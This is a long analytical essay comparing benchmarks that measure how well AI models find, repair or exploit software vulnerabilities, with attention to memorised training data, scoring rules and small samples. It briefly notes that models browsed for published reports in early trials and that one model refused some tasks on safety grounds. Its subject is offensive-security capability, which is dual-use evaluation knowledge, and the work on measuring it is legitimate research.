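Marking reports by a mechanical rule is crude, but it avoids relying on a judge that accepts wrong reports too easily. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *The History Is the Detector* to compare several complete bug-finding systems on wolfSSL, a widely audited library for encrypted connections. They took version 5.8.4 and built an answer key from the notes for the next three releases, which named 68 CVEs. They could locate 64 of these in the older code. A report counted as a hit if it named the same file and function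 as the later fix.

The paper's own system, BugStone-E2E, turns fixes for past CVEs into general rules about unsafe code. It then finds the places in a new program that match a rule and has a language model judge each one separately. The other three systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Visa, and ran with their default settings.

| System | Model | Known flaws found (of 64) |
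|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | GPT-5 mini | 33 (52%) |
| BugStone-E2E, two runs combined | GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5 | 35 (55%) |
| OpenAI's Codex security scan | GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) |
| Anthropic's reference harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) |
| Visa's harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) |

In the last two rows, the same model found five times as many flaws in the same code with one harness as with the other. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, scored higher than both larger models because it only had to answer narrow questions about places the rules had picked out. Each score measures a model and a harness together, so the scores cannot establish which model is best at finding vulnerabilities.

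The marking rule probably inflates the scores of systems that report a lot. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a report about a different mistake in the right function still counts as a hit, and this will happen more often the more functions a system names. BugStone's two runs produced 103 and 70 reports, compared with 52 for Codex and at most 26 for each of the others. However, the rule matched 59 of 63 decisions that Wu and colleagues had already made by hand. Two of the four errors gave a competitor credit for a flaw it had not identified.

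The first version of the test had only nine flaws, all found earlier by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Anthropic and Visa harnesses scored zero on those nine, but on all 64 flaws they scored 15 and 3, respectively (see table). A reader of the first version would have concluded that Anthropic's harness could not find flaws in wolfSSL, which is a good reason to be wary of every test here with only a handful of cases.

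Together, the systems found 43 of the 64 flaws, including eight that both BugStone runs missed. Four of the 21 they missed were in assembly code and a header file, which none of the systems reads.

BugStone did far worse on Pillow, an image library for Python. Wu and colleagues tested it on an earlier version of Pillow with 21 flaws that the maintainers later disclosed and fixed. BugStone never selected the code containing 14 of them, in eight cases because it had no rule for that type of flaw. A filter discarded two more, so only five reached the language model. A typical run reported one of the 21 flaws, and ten runs of the same test reported four between them.

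The same system with the same small model found about half of the known flaws in one library and about a twentieth in the other. Its output also varied between runs on Pillow. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 distinct places flagged appeared in all ten runs. Wu and colleagues rightly warn that results from wolfSSL, a single target, do not establish how the systems rank in general.

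### Were the flaws new to the models?

Every flaw in the wolfSSL test became public after the snapshot, but Wu and colleagues do not compare the snapshot date with the model's cutoff. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-5.5 gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.8, and Jang and colleagues could find no published cutoff for Kimi K2.5. wolfSSL's maintainers develop in public, so a fix could have been visible for some time before the release notes listed it. Some of the 64 fixes might be old enough to have been in Opus 4.8's training data. Sorting them would require the date each fix first appeared.

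Memory matters less for the systems that scored low. The Visa harness had only three hits, so memory could have contributed at most three. BugStone's result is more suspect, for a different reason. Its rules come from fixes for CVEs published between 2022 and 2026, a period that overlaps with the answer key, and the paper does not report removing wolfSSL's own fixes. If any of those fixes became a rule, the harness would have shown the model where to look and what to look for, however old the model's training data was. The poor result on Pillow suggests that the rules do not contain every answer, but the test that produced the 52% needs to be rerun using only rules from fixes available by the snapshot date.

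The earliest flaw in the WordPress study became public on 15 September 2025, and the researchers assumed that the models' training data ended by the middle of that year. The developers give later dates for two of the models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025. Jang and colleagues used May 2025 for the same model, which was probably its reliable cutoff. OpenAI's date for GPT-5.4 is 31 August 2025.

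All four flaws were disclosed after both dates, so the test remains sound for these two models, going by the disclosure dates given. But the margin for the earliest flaw is about two weeks, while the researchers thought it was at least two and a half months. WordPress plugin code is normally public, including old versions, so if a developer released the corrected version a few weeks before the advisory, the first public trace of the flaw could predate the cutoff. For the other four models, the study relies on its assumption alone.

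The researchers also argue that a leak would have shown up on Responsive Lightbox, the earliest of the four flaws. This has some merit, because if a model's training data ran a little past its stated cutoff, the earliest disclosure would be the most likely to be in it. But training data does not include every disclosure up to a date and none afterwards, and the four plugins differ greatly in how much people write about them. Responsive Lightbox had over 100,000 active installations and W3 Total Cache over 900,000, so a model's training data could easily have included the flaw in W3 Total Cache but not the one in Responsive Lightbox. Oddly, the self-hosted models did better than the leading commercial ones on W3 Total Cache, the reverse of the pattern on another of the plugins. This may have nothing to do with memory, but a missed flaw in a different plugin cannot explain it.

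The flaw is also hard to spot, which could explain the miss. The plugin cleans the incoming text and then alters it in a way that makes it unsafe again. In their reasoning logs, the models that looked at this code noted the cleaning step and concluded that the text was safe. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to pass over it. The 90 misses therefore don't show that the flaw was absent from the training data, since one or two models could have seen it once in training and been unable to recall it.

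The 90 misses are better evidence about whether the models obeyed the instruction not to browse the web. In early trials, some models had browsed and found the published reports, so the researchers told every model not to browse and relied on this instruction in the main experiment. A working demonstration of the Responsive Lightbox flaw was available online throughout, so a model that ignored the instruction would very likely have found it and reported the flaw. No model reported the flaw, which suggests that they mostly obeyed, at least on this plugin.

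The same question is open for N-Day-Bench. A reader asked mufeedvh whether the models could search the internet during the test and, if so, how the benchmark filtered out pages published after disclosure, but nobody in the thread answered.

### Code without a known flaw

Every case in N-Day-Bench's April run contained a vulnerability, so a model that always reports a flaw near the hint is never wrong to do so. The test therefore cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm on sound code. When a commenter suggested adding cases with no vulnerability, mufeedvh agreed and promised to include false-positive rates from the next run. He added that the rate was high and that Winfunc had spent a lot of research time trying to reduce it.

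Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, built VentiVul, a dataset of 200 CVEs disclosed from 1 May 2025 onwards, half in Linux and half in the Chromium browser. It contains 13,326 functions from the affected files and pairs each of the 263 vulnerable functions with its repaired version. The model classifies one function at a time as "vulnerable" or "non-vulnerable".

Lu and Lagaisse tested four open-weight language models, all released before the first disclosure date, so they did not need to rely on developers' stated training cutoffs. Some of the Linux fixes probably appeared in April 2025, because Linux CVEs normally come after the fix. But the models were already released or about to be released by then, so they are very unlikely to have trained on those fixes.

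The four models performed very poorly. Lu and Lagaisse use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The best model, Mistral-Small-24B with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 5.36%. About 2% of the functions are vulnerable, so labelling every function "vulnerable" would score about 3.9%.

The test also included two older kinds of detector, ReVeal and LineVul, which are much smaller models trained specifically to recognise vulnerable functions. They scored between 3.47% and 8.65%, depending on their training data. One version of LineVul caught every vulnerable function, but it did so by labelling nearly every function vulnerable.

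Another version of LineVul scored 91% on held-out examples from BigVul, the older collection it was trained on, and 6.87% on VentiVul. The same version scored 1.9% and zero on two other collections just as old as BigVul, so most of the drop must come from the change of dataset, and the newness of the flaws in VentiVul may have added nothing.

The pairs are the most useful part of the design. To get a pair right, a model has to call the old version vulnerable and the repaired version safe. Tossing a coin for each function would get about a quarter of the pairs right. Mistral-Small-24B did best of the four language models but got only 5.75% right, which suggests that the models mostly gave both versions the same answer. Yet the same model detected 46% of the flaws by Lu and Lagaisse's looser measure, which requires flagging only one vulnerable function per CVE. Any test without repaired or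 sound code can overstate a model's ability in this way.

VentiVul is weak evidence of what current models can do. The four language models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Lu and Lagaisse limited each answer to 384 tokens, a few hundred words at most, and switched off the reasoning mode of the one model that had it. The models also couldn't look at the rest of the program, and a function often looks unsafe only because the check that makes it safe is in the code that calls it. Heelan gave o3 the surrounding code for this reason, expecting more false alarms without it.

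## Do scores fall after the cutoff?

A model that gets many of its answers from memory should do better on flaws that became public before its training data ended than on later ones. Roberts and colleagues applied this reasoning to programming puzzles, and several security studies have since compared their models' results before and after the cutoff. The security studies' findings conflict, partly because the earlier and later flaws usually differ in more than their dates.

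Besides discovery, the four studies compared here ask models to repair flaws, classify pieces of code, or carry out steps of an attack. Memory helps more with some of these tasks than with others. A remembered patch is the whole answer to a repair task, but a remembered advisory may be of little help in building a working exploit.

### Repair scores before and after release

The clearest fall in scores is on a repair test. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a team of AI agents to turn public CVE records into working test environments. They built LiveCVEBench this way, a set of 190 repair tasks from 153 code repositories, with CVEs published between May and December 2025. The model gets a running copy of the vulnerable software and a bug report, written as an ordinary user would write it, that describes the symptoms but not the cause. The model passes if its change removes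 the vulnerability and the software still works.

Luo and colleagues tested ten models in four harnesses. The best result was 42.3%, from Claude Opus 4.5. When they divided the tasks by each model's release date, every model did worse on the CVEs published after its release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Terminus-2 harness. Luo and colleagues see the fall as a sign of possible contamination in existing benchmarks and as confirmation that the vulnerabilities themselves are changing. The more of the fall that changing vulnerabilities explain, the less can be due to memorization.

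Using the release date is a cautious way to keep known flaws out of a test. It works less well for this comparison, because the "before" group includes flaws that appeared after the training data ended but before the release. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) gives March 2025 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the ten models. Going by that date, every CVE record in LiveCVEBench is new to the model, including those published before its release. A few fixes may have been public earlier than their records, but memory of these flaws could hardly explain a fall in the model's scores at the release date.

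Because the exception was one pairing of model and harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores apparently did fall in other harnesses. Its training data was the same in every harness, so chance or the harness must explain some of the difference.

After reading the records of the runs, Luo and colleagues attributed most of the fall to familiarity with the repositories. They think the models may not remember exact patches but know the older codebases well enough to find the right place quickly. On CVEs from before its release, Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 on average, compared with step 10.3 on later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 in one earlier case. In one later case, it explored for 34 steps and ran out of time while struggling to set up tools to check its work.

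Unfamiliar code would likely cause a slow start, but so would code that is harder to work with. The trouble with the tools supports the second explanation at least as much as the first. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the fall in scores is weak evidence of contamination.

Szolnoki and Antal provide some evidence that unfamiliar projects alone can lower scores. They fine-tuned several small models (trained them further on a specialised collection) to label Java methods as vulnerable or safe, so they knew which examples this stage of training had included. One of these models, UniXcoder, had an F1 score of 0.446 on randomly selected test methods, 0.298 on methods from projects absent from the fine-tuning data, and 0.171 on methods from later CVEs. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B fell from 0.341 on the random selection to 0.062 on new projects, but only to 0.335 on later CVEs.

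### When the later flaws are a different kind of flaw

Szolnoki and Antal also ran larger language models on the same classification task. Their test set contains 12,139 methods linked to CVEs published from July 2023 onwards. For each model they flagged the methods whose CVE was no newer than the model's cutoff, since the model might have seen those flaws in training. To save money, they ran the language models on a sample of 200 methods. These are the results for the four strongest:

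| Model | Cutoff | Share of test set flagged as possibly seen | F1 on the whole sample | F1 on later flaws only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models scored higher on the later flaws, but their table shows that DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. Of the four weaker models, three scored higher and one stayed the same. They suggest that the earlier flaws were harder variants rather than easy ones the models had memorised.

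The sample is too small to show this, though it may be right. About one method in six in the full collection is vulnerable. If the same is true of the sample, it contains about 34 vulnerable methods, only about 14 of which are newer than Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. One more correct answer among those 14 could raise F1 by about 0.04, which is the model's entire gain. The comparison is also between the later flaws and the whole sample, which includes them, so any gap looks smaller than it is.

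A program that labelled every method "vulnerable" would have an F1 of about 0.29 on data with the same share of vulnerable methods. GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 barely beat this, so memory can't have added much to their scores. F1 also tends to rise with the share of vulnerable methods, so a slightly higher share in the later group could produce a gain by itself.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on separate stages of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The benchmark has 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems with 291 flaws, 208 with public CVEs and 83 without. Yang and colleagues compared nine models on flaws from before and after each model's cutoff. They found that the models did not consistently do better on the earlier flaws across the stages, and concluded that exposure to public CVE information had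 a limited effect.

In two of the stages, however, the results are consistent across all nine models, though in opposite directions. In the stage where the model lists weaknesses that might affect the target, all nine did better on the earlier flaws, and their overlap with the experts' list was 0.10 to 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the stage where the model has to write a working exploit, all nine did worse on the earlier flaws, by 0.29 to 0.75.

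The make-up of the groups might explain both results, but memory of the earlier flaws cannot easily do so. Yang and colleagues put the 83 flaws without a public CVE in the later group for every model. For Claude 3.7, the later group has 96 flaws, so only 13 are CVEs that appeared after the model's cutoff. The other 83 include weak passwords and faulty configuration, which may be hard to look up but fairly easy to exploit.

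In the gathering stage, the model also wrote web search queries, which a program ran live. This gave well-documented flaws an advantage whether or not the model remembered them. The comparison is therefore between documented and undocumented flaws, and it provides little evidence about the effect of the cutoff.

Jang and colleagues had the figures for such a comparison on KEX-bench, in which agents try to turn known kernel flaws into the building blocks of an attack, but they decided not to pool the results. They had 16 results on flaws newer than the model's cutoff, counting each combination of harness, model and task separately. These covered only three distinct CVEs, because the same flaw was counted again for each model and each harness that model ran in. Thirteen of the 16 were Windows tasks.

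When agents received no sample code that triggers the flaw, they succeeded in 34 of 275 attempts on Linux (12.4%) but only 3 of 220 on Windows (1.4%). Even if memory made no difference, a group of 13 Windows tasks and three Linux tasks would have an expected success rate of about 3.4%, less than half the overall rate of 7.5%. Pooling the Windows and Linux tasks would therefore have produced an apparent fall from the mix of tasks alone. With only 16 attempts, the most likely outcome would be no successes.

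The mix of models would have made this worse. Nine of the 16 results come from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which have the earliest documented cutoffs and therefore the most "new" flaws. Neither model solved any task in this setting, old or new. Jang and colleagues were right to report the number of recent flaws and leave out the success rate.

DeepBinary, which does test discovery, gives an odds ratio of 0.92 between the two groups, where 1 would mean no difference.

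### How large a gap chance can produce

Even if the earlier and later flaws are of the same kind, small numbers make the gap hard to measure. Suppose an invented model solves 24 of 40 flaws from before its cutoff and 9 of 20 from after it. Its success rates are 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 points. The usual approximation for the standard error of a gap between two proportions gives

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.136,

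or 13.6 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −12 to +42 points. The results are compatible with a very large fall after the cutoff, with no fall, and with a modest rise.

Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 later flaws. Adding earlier flaws, which are easy to collect, would help very little, because even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to about −7 to +37. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall from 60% to 45%, the examiner would need about 170 flaws in each group, but LiveCVEBench has only 190 in total.

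The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Flaws in the same project tend to be similarly hard to find, so the true interval is usually wider. Repeating runs on the same 20 flaws does not narrow the interval.

Agreement between models can mislead for a similar reason. Nine of the ten models in LiveCVEBench came out in the second half of 2025, so their "after" groups overlap heavily. If the tasks from the last weeks of the year happened to be hard, all nine scores would fall together and look like nine confirmations of the same finding. Drops are more persuasive when the models have different cutoffs and each model's score falls at its own. In LiveCodeBench, the collection of dated programming problems, the scores of DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o did fall at different dates, so a change in the problems is a less likely explanation there.

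### When no fall appears

Scores that stay level after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that a fall can appear or disappear depending on how the questions are worded, even when the source material and its dates stay the same. Their questions cover mathematics, physics, programming and news, but the problem isn't limited to those subjects.

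A language model used theorems from mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025 to write 1,643 questions, each requiring several steps of reasoning. Eight models with various cutoffs answered them. On average, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after a model's cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8. All eight models scored higher on the post-cutoff questions in physics.

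Zhang and colleagues then blanked out important words in the abstracts of papers from the same collection and asked three of the eight models to fill them in. This time all three did slightly worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points as graded by another language model. Three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

The same thing happened with LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite 400 of its problems so that the original solutions still worked. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores fell after their cutoffs on the original wording but showed no clear fall on the rewritten problems, although the models' training data was the same in both cases. Rewriting multiple-choice questions about dated news events reduced the fall but did not always remove it. GPT-4o-mini's fall shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0.

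*Test of Time* states that contamination can be present even when scores do not fall after the cutoff. This could happen in a security test for at least two reasons. The later flaws might be easier, which would offset the help that memory gave on the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their questions, since recent papers may include more trivial results. Alternatively, the model might have trained on the relevant documents but be unable to connect them to the question.

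The second possibility seems quite likely for vulnerability discovery. The advisory for the invented image library is a short English text about a missing size check, while the model in a discovery test sees thousands of lines of code and no mention of the advisory. The test is more like a rewritten question than a blank in a familiar abstract. If the model cannot connect the advisory to the code, its score is not inflated, even though its training data described the flaw. Level scores are therefore some evidence against a large effect of memory, provided the flaws in the two groups are similar, but much weaker evidence about what the training data contained.

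### Looking for memory directly

Some researchers avoid comparing different flaws by studying material they know a model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data. They chose 40 papers from that data and wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question about each. They then ranked documents from a sample of 10,000 using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer.

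For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the reasoning questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time. This fits the idea that rewriting a question weakens its link to the original document. But 40 papers is a small sample, and a question that copies most of an abstract is bound to resemble the paper it came from. The ranking also doesn't show whether the paper helped the model answer correctly.

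Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by deliberately including some of the test examples in their fine-tuning data. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. The difficulty of the test did not change, so it can't explain the gain. The gain is also two or three times as large as the differences in the JavaVulBench table, so it could easily go undetected in a small test.

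Leaks of this kind are probably more harmful than ordinary contamination, because fine-tuning concentrates on a small set of examples, which here came from the test itself. In ordinary contamination, an advisory is mixed in with an enormous amount of other training text and does not look like a test question. This may partly explain why the same team found no sign of memorisation when it probed PrimeVul.

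KEX-bench gives a rough idea of how much a model could gain from remembering public material. Jang and colleagues ran every task with a description of the flaw and the patch, then compared results with and without sample code that triggers the flaw. The sample raised the success rate from 7.5% to 22.8%, with 495 attempts in each setting. Remembering such a sample could hardly help more than having it in the prompt. Copying an old exploit from memory would not have been enough to succeed, since the exact target changed with every run.

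For this task, public material could triple the score, but more than three quarters of attempts would still fail. The figure does not apply to discovery, because the agents in KEX-bench had the patch in both settings and so gained nothing from remembering it. In a discovery test, a model that remembers which function the patch changed may need to do very little else.

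## Tests that do not rely on the cutoff date

An examiner who doesn't trust the cutoff date can test models on flaws they could not have read about. One way is to alter known flaws until a memorised description no longer fits. Another is to write new programs that contain flaws and keep them private. The examiner can also have models search real software for flaws that nobody has reported.

### Altering or moving known flaws

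*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) starts from 42 known flaws in programs written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent most memory errors. The researchers cut each vulnerable program, and its repaired version where one existed, down by hand to as many as three sizes (the whole package, the affected file and the affected function), all of which still compile. This gave 173 programs, 95 vulnerable and 78 patched. Software then rewrites the programs without changing what they do, such as by renaming functions or replacing one kind of loop with another, and tracks where the flaw ends up.

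Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had to decide whether each program was vulnerable and which lines were at fault. They judged 56% to 65% of the programs correctly, while answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored 55%. Their F1 scores for naming the faulty lines were between 17.5% and 23.2%. The flaws became public between 2018 and 2025, so the models had probably had many chances to read about them. Yet the neutral rewriting lowered the line scores by only 0.5 points on average (95% interval: −3.3 to +2.3). In earlier studies, rewriting code for other tasks lowered scores by 24% to 49%, so *RUSTMIZAN* reports no clear sign of contamination.

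The change in score varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.5 points, while Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 5.0. The gain is odd because disguising a familiar flaw should not help a model find it. Chance or a change in difficulty probably explains it, since each model had only one attempt at each program. A different set of rewrites, which added misleading comments and names, cut the average line score by about 27%. Models evidently rely on names and comments, so a model's score can fall after renaming even if the original was not in its training data.

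To check that rewriting the programs can expose memorisation, the researchers fine-tuned three small open-weight models on the unaltered test set. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, improved from 6.3% to 78.7% at identifying the faulty lines in the original programs, but scored only 7.5% on the rewritten ones. At identifying the faulty functions, it scored 82.1% on the originals and 61.4% on the rewritten programs. It had apparently memorised roughly where the flaws were and could still match the rewritten programs to the originals. Part of the drop in line scores may occur simply because rewriting shifts the code, which makes memorised line numbers wrong. Finding the right function is most of the task in a discovery test, so this kind of rewriting protects less well against memorisation than the line scores suggest.

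Records of individual runs can reveal memorization that the scores don't show. In a small subset of these records, the researchers found a case where Gemini 3.1 Pro, while examining a library called smallvec, recalled a CVE number and a suspected location without prompting. That CVE is not among the 42 in the benchmark, so the model seems to have remembered a different flaw in the same library.

Moving a flaw into another program changes more of what a model might recognise. *ZeroDayBench* (Lau, Sloot and colleagues, 2026) moves 22 critical flaws into different open-source codebases and tests whether models can find and patch them, given five levels of information about the flaw. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks autonomously. These models date from late 2025, and current ones may do much better. Each task also requires a patch, so a model that failed may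 still have found the flaw.

A model trained on descriptions of the original flaw may still recognise the copy. The copy may also look out of place in its new surroundings. A model could use that mismatch to find it, which would not help with a flaw that arose naturally.

Examiners can also plant flaws themselves. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the company's scanning system, which coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents, found all 21 flaws planted in a private test driver and raised no false alarms. Outsiders could not have published anything about these flaws. But whoever plants a flaw also decides how hard it is to find, and a perfect score means these 21 were too easy to reveal the system's limits. Korda and Evron cite research in which models did substantially worse on realistic flaws than on artificial ones, and warn that artificial test sets contain regularities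 a model can exploit.

### Writing private programs

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes the most labor-intensive approach. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines each, including games, network software and harmless imitations of malware. They compiled the programs in various ways, often adding protection against analysis, to produce 262 test cases with six tasks each.

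The SRE-Bench benchmark tests reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled form without the source code. Analysts often have to do this before they can look for flaws in commercial software. A high score does not show that a model can find flaws, because none of the benchmark's tasks require finding them.

Among gradable cases, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 149 of 181 (82.3%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 80 of 254 (31.5%) and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60 of 223 (26.9%). GPT-6 Astra often refused on safety grounds, and it succeeded in 57% of all 262 cases. In runs without safeguards or spending limits, it solved 88.0% of cases per attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts.

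Spence and colleagues also checked whether the expense was necessary. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 a widely used compression program with about 200 lines changed, compiled in eight ways. Both models solved all eight versions, in about ten minutes and for $2 to $3 each. On a new private compression program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at roughly ten times the cost.

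Spence and colleagues conclude that a model can still recognise lightly changed public code instead of analysing it. The function scores in *RUSTMIZAN* agree with this, but the public program may also have been easier to analyse for reasons unrelated to memory. Being new was not enough to make a program hard, since both models solved every version of another private compressor, which had only about 1,100 lines.

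Models could be trained on a private test if it became public, so Spence and colleagues do not release their programs. They offer to run other people's models on them instead, which lets outsiders obtain a score but not inspect the questions. They also limited their published descriptions to facts that a model could recover from the compiled files. Keeping the programs private does not prevent mistakes in building them, however. In an early version, the name of a hidden behaviour was still readable in the compiled program, and a model found the answer with a text search.

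An easier arrangement is to use public code and keep only the answers private, as Shi and colleagues do in VEX-BENCH. They examined the public code changes behind their cases and found no meaningful evidence that these gave the answers away. In a discovery test, though, a private answer would be a real flaw that the examiner knew about and had not reported, so keeping it private would leave the software's users exposed.

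### Searching without an answer key

A confirmed zero-day is strong evidence that the model found something new, because no description of the flaw existed for the model to remember or look up, and the examiner could not have revealed the flaw.

DeepBinary, the Windows kernel benchmark, takes this approach. Its 12 targets handle files, requests from local programs, and network traffic. Seven models each searched every target once in the December 2025 version of Windows. Each search ended after the model had written 3 million tokens (small units of text). The 84 searches took about 2,030 hours and cost $26,000.

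A model had to submit a program that crashes the kernel, along with an explanation of the cause. An automatic system then ran each program on four fresh virtual machines, and a report could count only if the crash happened again at least once. GPT-6 Sol judged the reports by comparing each explanation with the crash records and deciding whether the flaw duplicated an earlier finding, meaning that one small fix would repair both. The researchers reviewed the verdicts and corrected ten.

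| Model | Reports | Unique findings | Findings that still crashed Windows in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 25 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| All models | 334 | 248 | 110 |

The 248 findings are unique only within each model, so a flaw that two models found counts twice. Another 28 reports were valid duplicates, and 58 failed. In 57 of the failures, a required file was missing, the program would not build, or the system could not verify a crash. Only one report failed because its explanation did not match the crash. Whether a finding counts as valid therefore depends mainly on a repeatable crash. It depends much less on a language model's opinion than the scores in N-Day-Bench do. Some crashes were intermittent,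 and a stricter rule that required a crash in all four runs would have kept 189 findings.

The count of unique flaws depends on the judge. In separate checks, GPT-6 Sol rejected all 30 real crashes that the researchers had paired with false explanations, and it correctly grouped 48 reports of ten flaws. These results are reassuring, but the researchers wrote the false explanations themselves and did not test whether the judge would wrongly merge different flaws with similar crashes. GPT-6 Sol was also judging its own reports, though Claude Opus 5 gave almost identical verdicts on the same checks, which makes favouritism less of a concern.

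Three components that read disk images account for 186 of the 248 findings, so the totals describe those components much better than the kernel as a whole. The totals also depend on the model's tools. In a further experiment with a budget of 2 million tokens per search, GPT-6 Sol averaged 70 unique findings with its usual tool for reading compiled code and had 23 without it.

### What nine months of updates left

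To see which findings were new, the researchers reran the crash programs on the September 2026 version of Windows. Of the 248 findings, 110 still reproduced. These came from 70 distinct defects, and only 16 of them were found by more than one model.

No public update up to September had stopped these crashes, so the models could hardly have learned of the flaws from a published fix. The test does not quite prove that nobody else knew about the flaws, because Microsoft might have received a report and not yet released a fix. The researchers counted one of the 110 findings as possibly exposed to a public fix, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's weights came out in October, after an update that stopped one of its crash programs.

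The surviving findings were mostly the less serious ones. The judge classed 64 of the original 248 as flaws that might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges, and only ten of these still reproduced. Another 70 could crash the system, and 50 of those still reproduced. Microsoft had fixed the defect the model reported in 48 of the 54 serious findings that no longer worked. Most of the serious findings were therefore rediscoveries by September, even if the flaws were absent from the models' training data.

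Microsoft had fixed 228 flaws in these targets by September, which provides a partial list for checking the models' findings. The seven models together had found 58 of them (25%), including 37 found by GPT-6 Sol. This count is slightly generous because a fix counted as a match if it stopped a model's crash program at any point, even somewhere other than the flaw.

Microsoft reports far higher recall for its own scanner on two of the same components, 96% and 100%. Those figures cover confirmed cases from the previous five years, some of which may have appeared in the underlying models' training data. The scanner and the test also differ, so the gap does not measure how much memorization helped.

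The 25% is the models' recall on the list of 228 flaws, not on all flaws in the 12 targets. The list leaves out the 70 defects that still crashed Windows in September, and nobody knows how many other flaws are missing from it.

There are probably many more unfixed defects than these 70. If the models had found nearly everything, they would mostly have found the same flaws, but 54 of the 70 defects were found by only one model. When GPT-6 Sol searched again with different sets of tools, the number of distinct unfixed defects rose from 70 to 146. Its main searches also kept producing new findings, with 51 unique findings in the first million tokens, 22 in the second and 43 in the third.

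Models also missed flaws in code they had read, so a model's inspection of code does not show that the code is safe. For 77 of the 110 surviving findings, another model had inspected the same faulty function by the same point in its own search and never reported a unique flaw there.

### Did earlier fixes help the models?

Updates had stopped the other 138 crash programs from working by September, and a model could have learned about some of those fixes in training. Under DeepBinary's cautious rules for uncertain dates, this was possible for 27 of the 248 findings (11%), including the exception from DeepSeek, though the models may have worked out all 27 unaided. If the dates are right, the other 221 cannot have come from a public update in the model's training data.

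The researchers also compared fixes from before and after the cutoff for the four models with a published cutoff date. The odds for each group of fixes are the number of flaws the model found divided by the number it missed. The odds ratio is the odds after the cutoff divided by the odds before it, and it should fall below 1 if the model remembers the earlier fixes. The combined ratio for the four models was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.83.

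If a hypothetical model finds 10% of the flaws fixed before its cutoff, a ratio of 0.92 would mean that it finds about 9.3% of the later ones. The ends of the interval would correspond to about 4.9% and 16.9%. The result therefore does not establish that exposure had no effect, since it is compatible with a success rate that halves when memory cannot help and with one that is considerably higher on the later flaws.

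The interval is wide partly because the models found few of the flaws, and partly because there were few early fixes to compare. Most of the 228 fixes came out after all four cutoffs.

Even a narrow interval around 1 would leave some doubt, because the early flaws could be harder and cancel out an advantage from memory. A model also does not learn from every public fix. A Windows update, for example, consists of compiled files, and its advisory often reveals little about the faulty code. A model might gain nothing from most updates and a great deal from the few that someone explained in detail, so an average over all of them would make that effect look small.

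### Unknown flaws in a test of known ones

Tests built from known flaws occasionally turn up new ones. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. A model received the source files, the type of flaw and the expected error, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best, succeeding on 201 flaws (58%).

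The grading system runs each input on the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest version of the software. An input that still crashes the latest version may have hit something other than the known flaw. This check found three more vulnerabilities. Two were previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google. The third, in SpiderMonkey, had already been reported. A crash in the latest version therefore does not prove that a flaw is unknown, and the maintainers must also check it against their unpublished reports.

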